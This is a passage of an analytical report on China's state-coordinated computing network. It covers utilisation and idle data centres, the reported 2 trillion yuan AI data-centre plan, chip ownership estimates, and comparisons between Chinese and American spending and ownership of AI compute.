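The network has grown quickly by reported counts. By September 2026 the government had approved 17 regional nodes, according to Xinhua. National Business Daily reported that the China Computing Platform, a national marketplace and monitoring system, had more than 10,000 registered business users, over 200 providers and some 2,000 products, and was still connecting the platforms of 31 provincial-level regions. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026) repeated the product count in October. None of these figures measures how many card-hours customers bought.

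Xinhua's *织就算力经纬 赋能未来发展* (2026) reports that another system, for monitoring and dispatch, had connected about 70% of China's AI capacity by July. However, a centre can report its workload to such a system without accepting jobs from it. Yicai's *三部门：优化算力资源供给* (2026) reports that in November three ministries still listed building a unified national monitoring and dispatch platform as a task.

Only one published claim directly links higher use to connecting the centres. It concerns the national supercomputing internet, which pools more than 30 centres with about 200,000 GPU cards. Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president at a subsidiary of the server maker Sugon, told Xinhua that moving jobs between centres and away from busy hours had raised use across the network from under 50% to full load. CCTV reported the same improvement.

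The claim is plausible, because a queue shared by many centres can fill gaps that separate queues leave. But the company making it is involved in the project and gives no dates or definition of "full load", which could mean that customers have reserved every chip. Demand for AI computing also rose steeply in 2026, so some of the centres would have become busier anyway. A fair test would compare them with similar unconnected centres over the same months, and nobody appears to have published one. Even if the claim is right, 200,000 cards are less than a tenth of the AI chips that China bought in 2024 alone.

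### The "six networks" and the reported 2 trillion yuan plan

In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power grids, telecoms, underground city pipes and logistics. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, told China Daily that policy attention had moved from building computing facilities to whether businesses can find and use them. Yet the six networks are also meant to boost domestic demand, which gives officials a reason to keep building.

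On 9 June Bloomberg reported that the NDRC was leading work on a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a network of AI data centres. According to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026), the draft would connect scattered facilities into a single grid by 2028. China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of it, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips. Most of the money would come from government debt and state funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. Bloomberg's sources said the plan was at an early stage and could change.

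Beijing does not appear to have adopted the plan by late November 2026. The NDRC said on 31 July that it was drawing up plans for each of the six networks. On 11 September the State Council, China's cabinet, "studied" (研究) work on the computing network, according to the official account carried by Wallstreetcn's *国常会：进一步完善算力基础设施* (2026). It formally approved new rules for charitable foundations at the same meeting, so "studied" probably does not mean approved. The account mentions no budget and no quota for domestic technology. A national digital plan in October endorsed the network only in general terms, according to Yicai's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026).

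Official statements also put more emphasis on the market than Bloomberg's report did. Nine days after the report appeared, Li said that market forces would play the decisive role in construction. His statement does not rule out a network run by state carriers, since they are companies that sell computing power commercially.

Several larger or similar totals are in circulation, and they measure different things.

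| Amount | Period | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 trillion yuan | Five years | The draft plan for AI data centres, without private spending by Alibaba and Tencent | The Next Web |
| More than 5 trillion yuan | Five years | The same plan with the power grid included | The Next Web |
| 4 trillion yuan | 2026–30 | New direct investment in the computing network | Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) |
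| 3.8 trillion yuan | Cumulative to the end of 2030 | Information infrastructure, in MIIT's five-year plan | China Daily |
| More than 7 trillion yuan | 2026 alone | All six networks and related fields | CCTV |

The 4 trillion yuan figure is a forecast, not a budget. *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (Liu Yuanyuan, 2026) reports that the NDRC took it from an outside institution's estimate. Xinhua adds that most investment in computing comes from companies. The 4 trillion yuan may include some or all of the 2 trillion yuan in the draft plan, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

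### Orders, cheap power and domestic chips

Banks are helping to fund the new round of building. In September 2026 the state-owned Bank of China said that it and its partners would provide at least 300 billion yuan in finance by 2030 and support 100 major AI computing centres. Securities Times' *智算中心“满载”与“闲置”并存* (2026) reports that, to avoid more empty halls, officials approve projects that already have orders, and professional outside companies run them.

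The second safeguard addresses the poor operation that left many local centres idle. How well the first works depends on who places the order. If the buyer is one of the city's own agencies or another company the city owns, the contract may not reflect real demand. Builders relied too much on such buyers in the last boom.

Central policy on electricity prices is mixed. The July 2024 plan told local governments to end their own power discounts for energy-hungry industries and proposed higher rates for inefficient data centres. It also promised quicker energy approvals for AI centres in the national layout. Some local support has continued, as in Jiujiang. Data centres can also lower costs by connecting directly to wind and solar farms. At Zhongwei, in Ningxia, a 500-megawatt solar plant supplies a nearby computing park through four dedicated lines. A China Mobile manager told Xinhua that operating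 there saves about 100 million yuan a year in electricity compared with the east coast.

Reuters reported in 2025 that government guidance required new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. This is stricter than the 80% in Bloomberg's report, although that figure covers other core technology as well as chips.

The guidance gives Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market and their engineers more chances to improve the software. But it may add to the idle capacity that the network is supposed to sell. A local platform that follows the guidance cannot buy Nvidia chips, and Huawei's are in short supply. If the platform settles for a lesser-known brand to open on time, it may have chips that few customers know how to use.

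## State ownership in China compared with private ownership in the United States

American technology companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Everlyn and colleagues put total data-centre capacity in 2026 at 56 GW in the United States and more than 24 GW in China, so China has about 43% as much. The gap in computing capacity is wider. Guo puts the United States' share of the world total at 68.9% at the end of 2025 and China's at 14.5%, about a fifth as much. Weaker Chinese hardware is part of the reason. Guo explains that Chinese suppliers match foreign performance by linking more chips together, which takes several times as much floor space and as many servers.

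### Who owns the chips

Estimates of China's share of AI computing range from about 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip) out of 20 million worldwide, or about 14%. ChinaTalk's central estimates break down as follows.

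| How China gets the capacity | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 2.3% |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 3.5% |
| Other Chinese chips | 200,000 | 1% |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 2.3% |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 5.1% |

Epoch AI counts only legal foreign purchases and Huawei chips, which together come to 5.8% by ChinaTalk's numbers, so the two estimates agree fairly well. The figures for smuggling and rented capacity are the least certain, and ChinaTalk's estimate of the total ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

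Private ownership of the largest machines is recent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance worldwide rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. In 2019 the US Department of Energy had the leading machines. By March 2025 the largest known government-owned one, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, owned by the private company xAI. The data cover only 10–20% of such machines, but governments disclose more than companies do, so the real shift may be larger. Ownership has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

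Neither dataset shows how much the Chinese state owns. Pilz and colleagues class a machine as private if its owner is a company, which would include state-owned companies such as China Mobile. Epoch AI puts all buyers in mainland China into one category.

Guo contrasts China's 36.8% card-hour utilisation with a vacancy rate of about 1% in North American data centres, where customers have already rented 95% of the capacity under construction. But vacancy measures unrented space, so the closest Chinese figure is the 28.6% of racks that were not in use in June 2026. The gap is still large, but it is weak evidence of how heavily the chips are used in either country.

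### Spending

China reportedly plans to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years, or $59 billion a year. Reuters reported that large American technology companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, about twelve times as much. The latest spending guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft adds up to $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

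This comparison leaves out private Chinese spending. The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Adding the plan's $59 billion gives $198 billion, and the American figure is about three and a half times as large. This ratio probably understates the American lead, because the plan was still a draft and little or none of its money can have been spent in 2026. On the other hand, Rhodium's total omits ByteDance, which is not listed.

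The plan's total may also include private spending. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that officials gave the same 2 trillion yuan figure in January 2025 as the total investment a data infrastructure programme would generate. Such totals normally include companies' own money. However, The Next Web described the draft plan as excluding spending by Alibaba and Tencent.

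Comparisons of private companies alone put American spending at six to ten times the Chinese level. Moody's forecast roughly six times for 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of eight times. Rhodium estimated about ten times for 2025, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

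A dollar probably buys more building in China than in the United States, but less computing. Everlyn and colleagues find that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, at a unit cost that Western builders cannot match. But Guo says that advanced chips cost several times as much in China as abroad, and chips are the main cost of an AI centre. The American totals also include projects in other countries and some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

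Ma suggests that Chinese technology companies may spend less than American ones because they rely on state-backed data centres as much as on their own. This can explain only part of the gap, since a company that rents data centre space usually still has to buy the chips.

Money is also becoming a limit for Chinese AI companies. According to Yicai Global's *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*, the bank UBS saw little sign of a bubble in December 2025. Large Chinese cloud companies were then investing only half of their operating cash flow, compared with 71% for their American counterparts. By the second quarter of 2026, Everlyn and colleagues report, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were all spending more cash than they brought in. Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, quotes DeepSeek's founder: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Public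 money could help, but the state can provide it through loans or subsidies without owning the companies' computers.

### The officials' case

Chinese officials argue for a large state role in computing, but not simply for state ownership. MIIT's interconnection plan calls for a "market-led and government-promoted" (市场主导、政府推动) system in which users can get capacity from many owners through common platforms. Officials base their case for the state role on claims about infrastructure, electricity, small users and foreign pressure.

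Zhang Xianghong, who heads an official working group on data-infrastructure standards, told Wang and Wu that the national computing network is essentially digital infrastructure, and compared it to a highway with an emergency lane for remote surgery and ordinary lanes for model training. The comparison suits cables, power lines and technical standards, which last a long time and are wasteful to duplicate. It suits chips less well, because they age within a few years and rival companies can run separate clusters without much waste. This argument therefore supports a public network better than it supports public ownership of the computers connected to it.

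The electricity argument is stronger. Ma notes that China's energy plan for 2026–30 treats computing as a source of power demand, to be connected directly to wind and solar farms. The largest data-centre clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions that waste the most renewable power because the grid cannot absorb it. A data centre that uses this surplus takes little power from other users. Everlyn and colleagues report that China's state-owned grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan over the same five years, and they describe Chinese builders as largely free of power constraints. This is an achievement of state planning and state-owned grids, but private data centres can benefit from it as easily as public ones.

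Officials also expect pooling to make computing affordable for small users. Gong Jian, who heads a research institute at China Mobile's Hubei branch, told Wang and Wu that pooling idle machines gives AI start-ups fast computing without a large upfront investment. Commercial cloud services also do this. Even OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. A public pool would have to offer something more, such as lower prices (Gong gives no figures to compare) or access when larger customers have reserved everything else.

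The argument about foreign pressure became stronger in November 2026, when the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in other countries. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to ChinaTechNews's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027.

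Chinese chipmakers cannot yet replace the computing power lost to export controls. They supplied 41% of the AI cards shipped in China in 2025, according to IDC figures reported by The Decoder, but that share does not account for the cards' speed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Domestic supply protects China from being cut off completely, but leaves it with much less compute. This supply does not depend on state-owned data centres, since Alibaba and ByteDance are developing their own chips.

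### Western assessments

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium China, thinks the state can do most by using existing hardware better. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments on China's new five-year plan, Schaefer argues that the government can do little more to speed up chip development, which is now an engineering problem, but that it can send work to underused data centres, stop ill-considered local projects and move organisations onto large cloud platforms.

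That last measure complicates a simple contrast between state and private computing. Schaefer cites CAICT data that put cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States, and attributes the gap to state-owned enterprises and government agencies that run their own servers. Part of the government's remedy is to move these organisations to platforms like Alibaba Cloud, which is private, so better state coordination would reduce the amount of computing the state runs itself.

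Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics sees striking similarities between the American and Chinese AI plans. Both treat AI as a strategic contest and favour faster development and open models. Chorzempa finds the biggest difference in the role of the state. The American plan mostly removes obstacles for companies, while under China's plan the government helps to create chips, computing networks and a data market. The comparison covers what the governments intend, and Chorzempa does not claim that either approach produces more usable compute.

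*Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), is much more critical. It argues that East Data, West Computing led local governments to compete for investment and build more data centres than were needed, and that many may become stranded assets, too little used to repay their cost. Its example is Guizhou, which has not made a profit on its data centres despite large subsidies.

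The article's main statistical comparison is unsound. It contrasts utilisation "as low as 20 to 30 percent" in some western centres with a policy goal of more than 60%, but does not explain what the lower figure measures. It also describes Beijing's 60% and 50% thresholds as utilisation rates, when the July 2024 plan applied them to the share of racks in use. If the 20–30% refers to chips, a centre could have utilisation that low and still meet the government's target for racks. Cancelled projects, empty racks and operators' losses are better evidence of overbuilding.

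Everlyn and colleagues view the industry more favourably. They too find high vacancy, along with fierce price competition among developers, but report that companies have still built and filled AI data centres remarkably quickly. Their evidence comes largely from sites with big private tenants such as ByteDance and Alibaba, while The Strategist focuses on centres in western China that local governments promoted, so both accounts can be right about the places they describe.

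Schaefer, Chorzempa and The Strategist argue only about China and its competition with the United States. None of them uses China's record to argue for or against other governments owning computers large enough to train the most capable models.

### Do idle centres show that state ownership fails?

To show that state ownership causes idleness, one would need evidence that state-owned centres do worse than private ones in similar circumstances. The state carriers count against that claim, because they are profitable and their AI computing revenue is growing fast.

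The state-owned carriers' cloud services mainly serve government bodies and state-owned enterprises, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Some of their new revenue may therefore come from other parts of the state, which makes their growth weaker evidence of commercial success than it looks. MERICS also doubts that the carriers can compete in AI services without private partners. Their commercial success would matter more under the reported 2 trillion yuan plan, because they would run most of the new centres. An analyst quoted in RCR Wireless' *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* expects the plan to bring them new business but also a heavy investment burden.

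Private operators can fail too, and small size seems to hurt a centre whoever owns it. According to Guo, many small and traditional computing centres lose a lot of money, and those with fewer than 500 AI cards are caught in a price war. The few of these small centres that make a modest profit tend to have contracts with government or other reliable customers.

Chips and location also matter. Many local state platforms bought little-known brands of chips or built their centres far from customers. Export controls made the better chips scarce, and guidance for state-funded projects ruled out foreign ones. A private company under the same conditions might have done as badly.

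Critics of state ownership can reply that it causes idleness partly through such choices of location and chips. A private company would probably have chosen differently because it would have needed customers to pay for the site and chips. Local governments could accept poor commercial prospects because they also wanted investment figures, assets for their balance sheets and orders for domestic chipmakers. This argument is persuasive for local platforms, whose officials could gain from construction alone, but less so for the carriers, which already had customers before the boom.

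Some of the idle capacity was also deliberate. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that the central government endorsed building moderately ahead of demand. Building early can make sense for a power line that will last forty years, but an AI chip may lose much of its value before customers arrive.

Guo reports that among mid-sized centres, most of those that are state-owned or in western China are used much less than the leading projects. These figures cannot isolate the effect of ownership, because Guo groups state-owned centres with western ones and does not say who owns the leading projects or which chips they use. Isolating that effect would require comparing state and private centres of the same size, age and region that use the same chips.

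Full data centres don't prove that private ownership works either, because American owners could fill every rack and still lose money. Rhodium found that revenue from the 13 Chinese companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of their AI infrastructure spending in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together report about ten times the $10.7 billion in annual recurring revenue that Rhodium estimates for all Chinese models. That is about $107 billion, while four American companies are investing $720–740 billion in a single year. The comparison is rough, because those four companies have other sources of revenue and their centres will serve customers for several years.

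### Whose machines train China's leading models

Chinese companies have released some of the world's strongest open models, including Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Much of the evidence suggests that these models were developed on machines the Chinese state does not own, many of them abroad.

Rented foreign capacity makes up about 36% of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, more than any other source. Projects in South-East Asia contribute the most, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides for ByteDance. Everlyn and colleagues expected large Chinese technology companies to double their leased overseas data-centre capacity to almost 4 GW between 2026 and 2029. The forecast predates the November rule and excludes hundreds of thousands of GPUs that these companies rent from Western cloud providers.

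Latency is unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using this overseas capacity for large training runs, since a training cluster can be far from the engineers who use it. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use it this way because of latency, but ChinaTechNews calls renting it a crucial workaround for training the most advanced models. The effects of the November rule support ChinaTechNews's account. Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that losing overseas access could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. If state-backed centres in China had suitable chips to spare, these companies could have moved their work there with much less delay.

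Renting compute from foreign cloud companies also distorts cost comparisons. UBS estimated that leading Chinese internet companies' capital expenditure in 2025 was about a tenth of their American peers', yet they developed models of similar performance. Rent paid to a foreign cloud company is normally an operating cost, so the estimate would not include it, and the Chinese companies used more compute than their capital spending suggests.

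State-owned facilities may still have contributed to training Chinese models. Neither ChinaTalk nor ChinaTechNews identifies the clusters that trained particular models, and a carrier may own the building in which a private company keeps its chips. The state also invests in AI companies. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state-owned capital provided 82% of new outside money for Chinese venture funds in 2024, and that state investors have led some of the largest funding rounds in AI. A private Chinese developer could therefore be using Chinese state money to help pay for American-owned machines it rents in Malaysia.
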